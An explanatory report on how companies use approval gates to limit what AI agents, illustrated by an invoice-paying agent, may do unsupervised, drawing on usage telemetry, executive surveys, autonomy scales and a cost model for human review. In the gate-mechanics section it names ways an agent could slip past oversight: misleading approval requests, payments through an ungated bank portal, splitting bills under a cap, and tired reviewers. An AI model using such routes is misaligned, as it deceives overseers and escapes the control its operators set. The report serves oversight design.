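# Approval gates and the pace at which companies let AI agents act unsupervised

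## What it means for an AI agent to act without supervision

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Software that pays a supplier is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only explains how to pay one is not. This working definition comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Most agent products are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used ones, of which 24 were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

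A company that uses an AI agent has to decide how much the agent may do before a person checks its work. The company can require approval for every step, let the agent finish the job and read the log afterwards, or choose something in between. It is an open question whether regulators, lawyers, insurers and managers will keep companies close to step-by-step approval even as agents improve. The question is also hard to state precisely, because "autonomous" and "supervised" each cover several different arrangements.

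### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company buys parts from several hundred suppliers. Before it pays a bill, its staff compare the purchase order (what the company ordered), the goods receipt (what arrived) and the supplier's invoice, a check accountants call a three-way match. Amazon Business' *Spend management* describes a routine for corporate buyers in which any discrepancy is an exception that somebody must investigate by hand before the company pays. Some accounting software already uses AI to compare the documents. Sage Intacct's product documentation, *2026 R2 intelligent 3 way matching automation*, gives the example of an order at $5 an item and an invoice at $8, which the software flags so that a person can correct the entry or post it as it is.

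An agent that handles an invoice from start to finish reads it, finds the order and the receipt, compares all three and instructs the bank. This agent's ability, technical permission and authority are easy to confuse. Its ability is how well it does the work, for instance how many invoices in a thousand it matches correctly. Its technical permission is what the company's systems will let it do. If its login can read supplier records but not edit them, a forged email cannot get it to change a supplier's bank details. Its authority is what the company allows it to do without asking.

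An agent's technical access can differ from what the company permits it to do. Its login may work for payments of any size while company policy caps them at $500. The cap then depends on the agent following its instructions, and a company that wants a firmer limit will build it into the payment system. An agent can also have permission without access, as when the finance department has agreed that it may pay small bills but the IT department has not yet issued the credentials.

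Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, expects agent projects to fail most often where organisations do not distinguish an agent's ability to act from the access they have granted it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a related distinction between agency, which is the capacity to form and carry out an intention, and autonomy, which is how far the designers intend the agent to operate without its user. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and little autonomy. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, which a developer can set high or low for the same model with the same tools.

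Companies usually limit an agent's autonomy with an approval gate, a point at which the agent's action waits until a person accepts or rejects it. They can apply different approval rules to different action classes, which are groups of actions similar enough in risk to share a rule. For example, payments under $500 to known suppliers might form one class, and payments to an account that changed last week another.

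### From approving every step to auditing afterwards

Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month and the agent takes four actions on each: it records the match, schedules the payment, releases it and notifies the supplier. If a clerk must approve each action, the clerk makes 4,000 decisions a month. Under output review, the clerk checks the 1,000 payments the agent has prepared before they reach the bank, but not the steps that led to them. Under exception review, the clerk sees only the invoices flagged by a rule, an automated check or the agent itself. If 80 are flagged, the other 920 are paid without human review. Under auditing, all 1,000 payments go out and someone checks a sample of 50 at the end of the month.

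Unsupervised deployment means using an agent without a person reviewing its individual actions and outputs before they take effect. The audited agent is unsupervised in this sense, and so is the agent under exception review when it makes its 920 unflagged payments, although a person supervises the other 80. The timing of the review matters more than its extent, so a clerk who reads the whole batch the morning after its release is auditing rather than supervising.

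Exception review also misses any problem that the flagging system fails to detect. A bill for goods that nobody ordered will fail the match and go to the clerk, but a fraudulent bill that agrees with a forged order and a forged receipt will pass and be paid without anyone reviewing it first.

Anthropic argues that good oversight does not require a person to approve every action, as long as someone can intervene when it matters. That seems right for programming, where a bad change to code can usually be reverted. It seems to fit bank transfers less well, because the chance to intervene may pass within seconds.

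### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers have ranked these arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles to the car industry's levels of driving automation. According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some scales for AI agents rank them by how well they perform their tasks, some by the agent's role towards its user, and some by the user's role towards the agent.

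Gartner's scale, published in May 2026, has four levels. An "observe" agent can only read defined data sources, and only the person who asked sees the result. An "advise" agent drafts or recommends, and people review all its output and carry out the actions themselves. An "act with approval" agent can write data, send messages or change settings, but only after a person approves each action. An "act autonomously" agent works within set limits while people review exceptions, logs and aggregate results.

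Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy and name each after the user's role. The operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. The collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent. The consultant gives advice and preferences to an agent that leads the work. The approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle or needs a credential or approval for a consequential action. The observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

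The two scales match less closely for the invoice agent than their shared terms suggest. Neither source makes this comparison, but it follows from their descriptions.

| Arrangement | Gartner | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk does the matching and asks the agent to look things up | 1, observe | 1, operator |
| Agent drafts each payment; clerk checks it and enters it | 2, advise | 1, operator |
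| Agent makes each payment, but only after the clerk approves it | 3, act with approval | Low, close to 1 |
| Clerk and agent divide the invoices and can take over each other's | No clear counterpart | 2, collaborator |
| Agent runs the process and consults the clerk on difficult suppliers | No clear counterpart | 3, consultant |
| Agent pays alone and stops only for large or blocked payments | 4, act autonomously | 4, approver |
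| Agent pays everything; staff read the logs | 4, act autonomously | 5, observer |

"Approval" means different things to Gartner and to Feng and colleagues. For Gartner, an agent that acts with approval can do nothing to the outside world until a person signs off. For Feng and colleagues, the approver is barely involved, and an agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy however capable it is. Two companies could therefore both report that their agents "act with approval" when one means 4,000 human decisions a month and the other means 80. Gartner's top level also combines exception review with auditing, even though whether a person sees a doubtful payment in time to stop it depends on which of the two is used.

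A scale of this kind classifies a setup, and one product can support many setups. Staufer and colleagues applied the five user-role levels to their 30 products, working from public documents without testing the software. They found that people set up a typical enterprise agent by hand, choosing its triggers, actions and guardrails, often with AI help at level 1 or 2. They also found that the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval of actions by default, but the ones that start automatically can run in the background without it. *Defining AI Agents*, by contrast, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The disagreement is probably over what "fully autonomous" means. An invoice agent that pays only suppliers on a fixed list, up to a fixed cap, with nobody involved while it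 runs, is at level 5 by the user's role, but few people would call it fully autonomous in any broader sense.

### Three claims inside the word "throttled"

The prediction that institutions will limit AI agents' autonomy combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Authority lags ability: companies let agents do less without asking than the agents are able to do.
2. Institutions cause the lag: rules, liability or organisational caution hold authority down, and the unreliability of the agents does not explain it.
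3. The lag will last: it will persist for years as agents improve, and will not close once companies have had time to adjust.

Institutional throttling means that rules, liability or caution keep an agent's authority below what its measured reliability would justify. A gap between what an agent can do and what it may do without approval can be sensible. Suppose the invoice agent can process any bill the company receives but sends 10 of its 1,000 monthly payments to the wrong place. At an average of $2,000 a payment, the company has $20,000 to chase each month. A finance director who has a clerk approve the payments is not throttling the agent, because its error rate justifies the check.

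Feng and colleagues propose a procedure for finding the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate, *T*. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches *T*, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user begins to approve and reject actions, then to offer advice, and so on down the levels until the agent succeeds. If *T* is 50%, the invoice agent may pass alone, and any approval gate then looks like a lag. If *T* is 99.9%, which is closer to what paying bills requires, the agent may need a clerk for the exceptions. If part of the lag disappears when *T* is raised to the standard the job requires, that part is prudence, and only the rest can be throttling.

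If a later version of the agent misdirected 1 payment in 1,000 and the company's own staff misdirected 3, still requiring a signature on every bill because the auditor wants a human name there would look like throttling. That judgment would also depend on how serious the errors were, since the staff's three might be typing slips and the agent's one a forged invoice for $400,000. Often nobody has measured the error rates. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or in pilots, three quarters of which evaluated those agents without any benchmark set. When no one has measured an agent's reliability, caution about it is hard to classify as either prudence or throttling, and much real caution may be of this kind.

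The available surveys bear on these claims unevenly. On the lag, they mostly record authority and leave ability out, and they disagree even about authority. Vanson Bourne, a research firm, surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers, and Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that more than half described AI that either works inside set rules with nobody routinely checking it or carries a process to its end without a person signing off. That count takes in older scripted automation as well as agents. PYMNTS, a publisher of payments news and research, found that only 20% of large US companies would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. (Anthropic's term for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise is "deployment overhang".)

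Survey answers about what holds agents back seem to depend on who is asked and how. Among the practitioners building agents whom Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in development, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. By contrast, 51% of executives told PYMNTS that internal barriers hold AI back more than technology does, though "internal barriers" is a much wider category than rules and liability. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior leaders, 55% put the reliability or judgment of agents among their top three barriers to deployment. None of these questions isolates the case that matters, in which a company trusts its agent's record but still withholds authority.

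There is least evidence on how long the lag will last. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that let agents make certain changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. If caution were simply wearing off, we would expect the share to rise. But two readings a month apart are too few to establish a trend, and the figure combines organisations that already allow such changes with those that only plan to.

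Several observers nonetheless expect companies to stay cautious. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after something goes wrong. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle, while others treat it as a stopgap until the models improve.

*The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent*, a column in NDTV Profit, argues that competition will push firms to delegate to AI agents. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview in Homeland Security Newswire, RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a less noticeable route, in which each decision to hand something to an AI makes sense by itself but thousands of them add up to a situation where no person is really deciding. He adds that an AI can also shift decisions by shaping the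 options people see. For example, a clerk might keep approving every batch of invoices while an agent chose which invoices went into it, and the number of approval gates would stay the same.

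## How much authority companies have given agents so far

Evidence about agents' authority comes from AI providers' records of what agents running on their models do (telemetry) and from surveys that ask managers what their companies allow. The two seem to conflict. Anthropic's records show that experienced users use auto-approval more, while executives tell KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, that they are adding human checks. Much of the conflict arises because the two methods count different things.

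### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sets of records. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. Anthropic cannot reliably link these calls into whole jobs, so it assessed each one separately. The second set came from Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it sees little besides software work there.

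Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, so Claude classified each call using the instructions and conversation around it. Staff checked the results against internal data where they could. By Claude's classifications, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Actions that appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, made up 0.8%.

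The 73% figure probably overstates supervision. When staff checked Claude's classifications, the calls it labeled as having no human involved nearly always had none, but it sometimes detected a human where there was none. For example, a user's message that an agent is moderating can look like a person giving the agent instructions. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. The figure also misses some supervision, because a customer may check the agent's work in software that Anthropic cannot observe. If an invoice agent's payments wait in a bank's portal until a clerk releases them, the agent may look unattended in the API records.

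The 0.8% is a share of calls, and the share of jobs that include an irreversible step could be much larger. An invoice agent might make 20 calls to read and compare documents and then one call to release the payment. Under 5% of its calls would be irreversible, yet every invoice would involve one. In the sample, 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls.

Claude also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and few groups of calls scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real and suspects many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

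At the time of the study of Claude Code records, the default settings required users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which removes that requirement, in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions.

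Anthropic believes experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step. The reasons for interrupting, which Claude inferred from a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only partly support this. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Some corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but most of these interruptions look like ordinary steering. Users also interrupt after the agent has started work, which may be too late to stop a step that takes effect immediately.

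The rise in auto-approval may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions completed them within about five months, or roughly five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to trust the agent from the start. The comparison by experience does not distinguish this from individual users coming to trust the agent more over time.

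The auto-approval rate also does not show how often code is released without anyone reading it. These were interactive sessions, and a programmer who lets Claude edit 30 files without asking may still test and read the code before releasing it.

On the API, human involvement fell as tasks became more complex. Claude identified it in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users. If so, a company that gives its agents larger jobs may reduce supervision without deciding to.

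The agent makes up for some of the missing checks by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

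### Whether the records show a deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from the study that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, which it called a "significant deployment overhang". The main evidence is how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

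The longest turns grew smoothly. Anthropic reasons that if autonomy depended only on the model's ability, they would have jumped each time it released a better model. Part of the growth must then have come from elsewhere, for instance from users who learned to trust the tool, and existing models must already have been capable of longer unattended work.

The second step is weaker than the first. Anthropic itself lists product improvements among the possible causes. If better software around the model helps it find files or run tests more reliably, the agent has become more capable even though the model is the same. We would expect many small improvements of this kind to produce a smooth rise, with no ability left unused.

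Turn length is also a weak proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and an agent that splits work among subagents may too, so turns can get shorter even as users delegate more. Harder tasks and commands that hang make turns longer. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter again. Anthropic attributes this to the user base doubling by mid-February, and perhaps to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. If so, a change in users could presumably also lengthen the longest turns without anyone giving agents more authority.

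Anthropic's second piece of evidence is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. The figures are good evidence that staff intervened less as the agent succeeded more often, but weaker evidence of a gap, because staff may have been keeping pace with the agent's improvement.

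Anthropic warns against directly comparing its Claude Code data with outside tests. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need, whereas the Claude Code figure is the time the agent ran, and an agent may do five hours of human work in far less. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences, and a task such as paying bills requires a success rate far above 50%.

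So the study makes an overhang plausible for programming but doesn't measure its size. The evidence is weaker for other work, because nearly half the API calls were for software engineering and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Code is unusually easy to test before release. Anthropic says it is an open question whether other fields will follow the same course, and notes that in law, medicine or finance, trust could grow more slowly because of the effort needed to check an agent's work. All the data came from one provider, which sells the agent and stands to gain if customers delegate more. The data ended in early 2026, and use has continued to grow since. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, running to April 2026, and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

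The study is even less informative about how much companies restrict what agents do unsupervised. Claude Code's users can generally choose their own approval setting. They might leave approvals on because of an employer's rule, the default, habit, or a sound judgment that the agent makes too many mistakes, and the records look the same in each case.

### What companies say they allow

Unlike usage records, surveys can cover companies that have given agents little or no authority. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees. Three quarters were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defined as goal-driven tools that do not require human oversight. The 15% includes companies that were only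 considering such agents, so fewer were running them. Vanson Bourne's much higher figure of more than half comes from a later survey with a looser question.

McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten organisations overall were scaling coding agents, as were 31% of the larger ones. These figures don't measure how much authority the agents have, because a company counts as scaling agents whether its agents wait for approval or act without it.

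KPMG's quarterly survey of US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue comes closer, because it covers how leaders plan to manage the risk from agents. The figures for the first three quarters of 2025 are from KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), and the deployment figure for the fourth quarter is from KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026). The 2026 figures are from KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) and *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), except the latest deployment figure, which is from Blake's *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

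| Share of companies (%) | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying agents | 11 | 33 | 42 | 26 | 55 | 53 | 62 |
| A person validates outputs but not each action | – | 25 | 42 | – | 57 | 52 | – |
| Not yet comfortable with autonomous agents; will require human oversight | – | 45 | 61 | – | – | – | – |
| No access to sensitive data without human oversight | – | 45 | 63 | 60 | – | – | – |
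| Some high-risk uses where agents may not decide alone | – | – | – | – | 43 | – | – |

The figure for output review, in the second row, more than doubled between mid-2025 and early 2026. Some companies may have tightened control by adding output review where they had no review before, while others may have loosened it by checking only the result instead of approving each step. The question did not cover companies' earlier practices, so the increase could reflect either change or both.

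The other answers from the third quarter of 2025 suggest a third explanation. In that quarter, output review rose by 17 points, discomfort with autonomous agents by 16 and restrictions on sensitive data by 18. The share of companies looking to deploy agents from trusted technology providers rose by 19 points, from 55% to 74%. When answers with different implications all rise by nearly the same amount, they most likely share a cause. For example, more companies were deploying agents, and companies using agents have more reason to adopt risk controls of every kind. The sample may also have changed. Either way, these increases are poor evidence that companies replaced one form of oversight with another.

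The samples are also small. The third-quarter 2025 survey covered 130 leaders, according to CIO Dive, and KPMG questioned 204 in the second quarter of 2026. Even if those 204 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 52% would be about seven points, so the fall from 57% may be noise. The deployment series has a larger problem, because it drops from 42% to 26% in one quarter and then more than doubles in the next. Companies are unlikely to have withdrawn and reinstated agents on that scale, so a change in the question or the respondents is a more likely explanation.

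"Deployment" is also a broad category. The 53% for the second quarter of 2026 combined companies that were scaling agents across several functions (29%), coordinating several agents across workflows (18%) and developing or implementing systems of multiple agents (6%). The share coordinating several agents doubled from 9% that quarter, while total deployment hardly changed. Companies that already used agents may therefore have been giving them longer chains of work, which would not raise the total.

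The share of companies that rely on output review is more informative than its trend. Just over half of these large companies said they would have a person validate what an agent produces without overseeing each action, which made this their most common approach to agent risk. This approach leaves the agent's intermediate actions unsupervised, although KPMG calls it "human in the loop", which could suggest that a person approves every step. Programmers work in much the same way when they turn on auto-approval and then review the code, so the executives' answers are consistent with the usage records on this point.

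In KPMG's second-quarter report, the most common trigger for overruling an AI's output was a conflict with regulatory or legal requirements (47%), followed by a confidence or quality score below a limit (43%). A third of leaders said overrides happen case by case without formal criteria, and only 29% named a predefined risk threshold. Exception review needs a rule for what counts as an exception, and many of these companies seem not to have written one.

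### The jump from 22% to 67%

Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, reports on a KPMG survey of technology-sector leaders released in October. The share who had identified high-risk uses in which AI may not decide autonomously rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter, which appears to show companies taking authority back quickly. However, KPMG's own first-quarter report puts the share at 43%, as the table shows.

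The figures are compatible because they describe different groups at different times. The 43% covers large US companies in all sectors early in the year, while Blake's figures cover only technology leaders. KPMG's second-quarter report gives no figure for this item, and its global third-quarter survey is not clearly a substitute because it covers a different population from the US series, 2,131 leaders in 20 countries (Sugue, 2026, *KPMG survey finds AI shift to governance & security*). The numbers therefore do not form a single trend from 43% down to 22% and up to 67%.

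The size of the jump is uncertain too. Blake does not say how many technology leaders KPMG questioned. If they were part of the quarterly US sample, there might have been only about 30. With 30 randomly chosen respondents in each quarter, the margin of error on the change would be about 22 points, so a measured rise of 45 points could reflect a true rise of between 23 and 67. Chance alone would not explain the rise, but a difference in who answered each quarter might explain much of it.

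Even if the jump is real, it does not show that these companies reduced their agents' authority overall. Blake adds that agent deployment in technology organisations had reached 100%, and companies that are about to let agents act alone have the most reason to write down where agents may not do so. For example, a company that bars its invoice agent from changing suppliers' bank details, and in the same week lets it pay any bill under $500 without asking, has identified a high-risk use and also given the agent more authority than before.

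### Why usage records and surveys can disagree

The most important difference is that surveys count companies while usage records count actions, so an accurate figure from one is a poor guide to the other. Suppose nine out of ten companies each run a finance agent that takes 50 actions a day, all approved by a clerk, and the tenth runs coding agents that take 10,000 actions a day without asking. A survey would show that 90% of these companies require approval, while usage records would show that about 96% of actions went ahead without it.

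Counting API calls seems to understate how widely companies use agents outside programming. In KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2025, 95% of companies had put agents into technology or IT workflows, 89% into operations and 45% into finance. In Anthropic's API records, finance made up at most a few percent of calls. Coding agents dominate a count of calls because they work through long series of small edits and tests, and Anthropic notes that its sampling overrepresents them.

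Usage records also omit the uses that companies forbid. If a bank forbids agents to approve loans, the ban may appear in a survey, but the provider has no loan approvals to count. It records only the bank's calls for uses the bank considers safe. As more companies ban risky uses, the average recorded call could become less supervised and less risky, even as surveys showed companies growing more cautious.

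Executives also describe policy, which can differ from practice. KPMG's questions about managing agent risk refer to the next 6 to 12 months, so the answers mix what companies do with what they intend. EY (2026) polled 500 leaders of US technology companies in February 2026, who reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight. Executives who answer surveys may therefore not know what many of their company's agents are allowed to do, although EY asked about whole projects, so the figure does not mean that half of all agents act without approval gates. Blake cites a similar finding from Delinea, an identity-security company, that 99.7% of IT and security leaders report a formal policy on agents' access to data, but technical controls often do not enforce it.

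The most useful measure of how quickly companies are letting agents act unsupervised would be the share of actions of a given type that take effect before anyone reviews them. Neither method provides this figure. A bank would want to know it for payments, and a software company for changes to live systems. Averages across all types of action can change because companies change their rules or merely because they use agents for different work.

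### Forecasts to 2028

In the best-known forecast, Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that agentic AI would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. In its press release, Gartner does not define a decision or explain how it arrived at the number. The definition matters a great deal, because companies might pass 15% early under a generous one but could miss it under a strict one, even if they use agents everywhere. In the invoice example, an agent under exception review pays 920 of 1,000 bills without a person, which is 92% of payment decisions. If a clerk approves every payment instead, the share is zero, unless the agent's judgment that an invoice matches its order also counts as a decision.

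Gartner has also published two easily confused forecasts that companies will pull back from agents, both using the figure of 40%. In the same June 2025 release, it predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. A cancellation over cost doesn't show whether the company trusted the agent. The May 2026 forecast, that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027, is directly about authority.

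Gartner blames the expected demotions on badly matched controls, because companies treat agents as either locked down or fully trusted. Tight controls on simple agents slow the work and push staff to build their own agents outside the official process, while loose controls on more autonomous agents let incidents happen. The forecast also implies that companies will rapidly give agents more authority before withdrawing some of it. For 40% of enterprises to demote autonomous agents by 2027, at least that many must first have let agents act autonomously, but in mid-2025 only 15% of Gartner's respondents were even considering fully autonomous agents. The 2026 category is somewhat wider, since it includes agents whose exceptions people review.

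Baumann, in the newsletter *Human in the Loop*, cites "Gartner's data" for a more restrictive forecast that unsupervised AI will remain below 10% of all agentic deployments through 2028. Baumann names no Gartner report, the forecast could not be traced to one, and none of the three Gartner press releases discussed above contains it. It is safer to treat the forecast as unconfirmed.

Even if the claim is genuine, it is narrower than it sounds, because Baumann defines the unsupervised category as full autonomy with neither approval nor active monitoring. An agent that pays bills without prior review falls outside that category if an employee watches a dashboard and can reverse its actions. Companies could therefore remove most of their approval gates by 2028 without making the forecast false. Anthropic's finding that at least 27% of API calls showed no sign of a person does not refute the forecast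 either, because the figure is a share of calls, not deployments, and someone may have been monitoring the agents in ways the records do not show.

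## How an approval gate works and when it is worth its cost

Whether an approval gate is worth its cost depends on how it works, what is at stake in each action and how busy the reviewers are. A gate might stop most fraudulent payments for a few dollars each, or it might cost more than all the errors it prevents.

### From proposal to record

When a gate applies to a payment, the invoice agent must submit a request instead of instructing the bank directly. The request gives the supplier, the amount, the bank account and usually a short explanation. The request can be misleading. If the agent writes the explanation and leaves out that the supplier's account changed yesterday, the clerk will approve a payment that looks routine. A gate also covers only the route on which the company installed it. If the agent's login also works in the bank's own portal, the agent can make payments there without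 submitting a request.

Software then applies a rule to decide whether to hold the action. The rule may be a fixed limit, such as $500, or an AI model's estimate of the risk. A fixed limit is easy to get around, for example by paying a $900 bill in two halves. A risk estimate needs a standard of what counts as risky, and people don't fully share one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which describes an open-source system for screening agents' actions, reports only moderate agreement among the people who labelled 125 actions by risk. Their score was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Any rule will therefore hold some actions that a sensible reviewer would have let through, and let through some that the reviewer would have held.

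A held request waits until a clerk is free, and the company has to choose in advance what happens if nobody answers. If the software releases payments after an hour, those held overnight go out without review, and if it cancels them, good suppliers go unpaid. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance rules into agent systems, treats human review as too slow when the expected wait exceeds the time in which the company could still undo the action without mounting costs. If requests arrive faster than staff can handle them, *SARC* gives the company four options: add reviewers, send them fewer requests, block that class of action outright or refuse by default.

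The clerk then reads the request and approves or rejects it. The clerk can approve a bad payment or reject a good one, and may not have the documents needed to tell them apart. After an approval, the software has to make exactly the payment that the clerk saw. If it looks up the supplier's account number again when it pays, the approved payment could go to a fraudster who changed the supplier's record in the meantime. The company can prevent this by tying the approval to a fixed copy of the payment details.

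Last, the system keeps a record. A log of only names and the word "approved" is little help, because a year of approvals could mean either that the agent is excellent or that the reviewer never reads the requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they override the agent. It also recommends adding known-bad requests to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

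### When a gate pays for itself

A gate saves money only when the reviewer stops a harmful action. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *c* the catch rate and *L* the loss from a harmful action. The average saving per action is then *p·c·L*.

Against this, the company pays *r*, the cost of review and delay, on every action it gates. It cannot reserve the expense for the bad ones because, as *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes, nobody can find out for free whether an AI's output is correct before reviewing it. The gate also does some damage of its own. A share 1 − *p* of the actions are good, the reviewer wrongly stops a share *f* of those, and each one is worth *v* to the company. The gate pays when the saving exceeds both costs:

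*p·c·L > r + (1 − p)·f·v*

Suppose 1 in 500 of the invoice agent's payments is harmful and each harmful payment costs $5,000. The expected loss per payment, *p·L*, is then $10. A check costs $2, roughly three minutes of a clerk's time at $40 an hour, and the clerk never stops a good payment, so *f* is zero. The gate therefore saves money only if *c*, the share of harmful payments the clerk catches, exceeds $2 ÷ $10, or 20%. Over a month of 1,000 invoices, the company spends $2,000 on checks to guard against, on average, two harmful payments that would cost $10,000.

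Wrong rejections slightly raise the required catch rate. A clerk who rejects a good invoice usually delays it rather than cancelling it, so *v* might be a lost early-payment discount of $50. If clerks reject 1% of good invoices, the required catch rate rises from 20% to about 25%.

The threshold is far more sensitive to *p* and *L*. The table keeps *r* at $2 and *f* at zero, and all the figures are illustrative.

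| Type of payment | *p* | *L* | Expected loss, *p·L* | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 1 in 500 | $5,000 | $10 | 20% |
| Small bill, known supplier | 1 in 500 | $200 | $0.40 | Cannot pay |
| Very large bill | 1 in 500 | $50,000 | $100 | 2% |
| Supplier's account just changed | 1 in 50 | $5,000 | $100 | 2% |
| Base example, more reliable agent | 1 in 5,000 | $5,000 | $1 | Cannot pay |

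A $2 check on a small bill loses money even if the reviewer catches every bad payment, because the expected loss without a check is only 40 cents. For a payment to an account that has just changed, the check is worthwhile even if the clerk catches only 1 bad payment in 30. Applying a single approval rule to every payment is therefore wasteful, and the waste is hard to see in the averages. Suppose 900 of the month's 1,000 invoices are small bills and 100 are payments to changed accounts, and the clerk catches half of all harmful payments. The average expected loss is $10.36, almost the same as in the base example, and checking every payment saves a net $3,180. Checking only the 100 risky payments would save a net $4,800, because each check on a small bill loses $1.80.

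This calculation assumes that the clerk is as careful with 1,000 requests as with 100, which seems unlikely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a malicious action is more likely to get past a tired reviewer whose guard sends five hundred actions a day than a reviewer whose guard sends five. If the 900 extra requests reduced the clerk's catch rate on the risky payments from 50% to 40%, the company would lose another $1,000 a month.

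The condition also shows that a sensible gate can become wasteful as the agent improves, even if the gate itself doesn't change. In the base example, a clerk who catches half the harmful payments is worth the money until the agent's error rate falls below 1 in 1,250. But the company must know that the rate has fallen, and showing this takes a lot of evidence when errors are already rare.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives a closely related rule from a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts. A reviewer should look at a draft only if its risk of error exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the loss from an error. When *f* is zero, the condition above rearranges to the same form, *p > r/(c·L)*.

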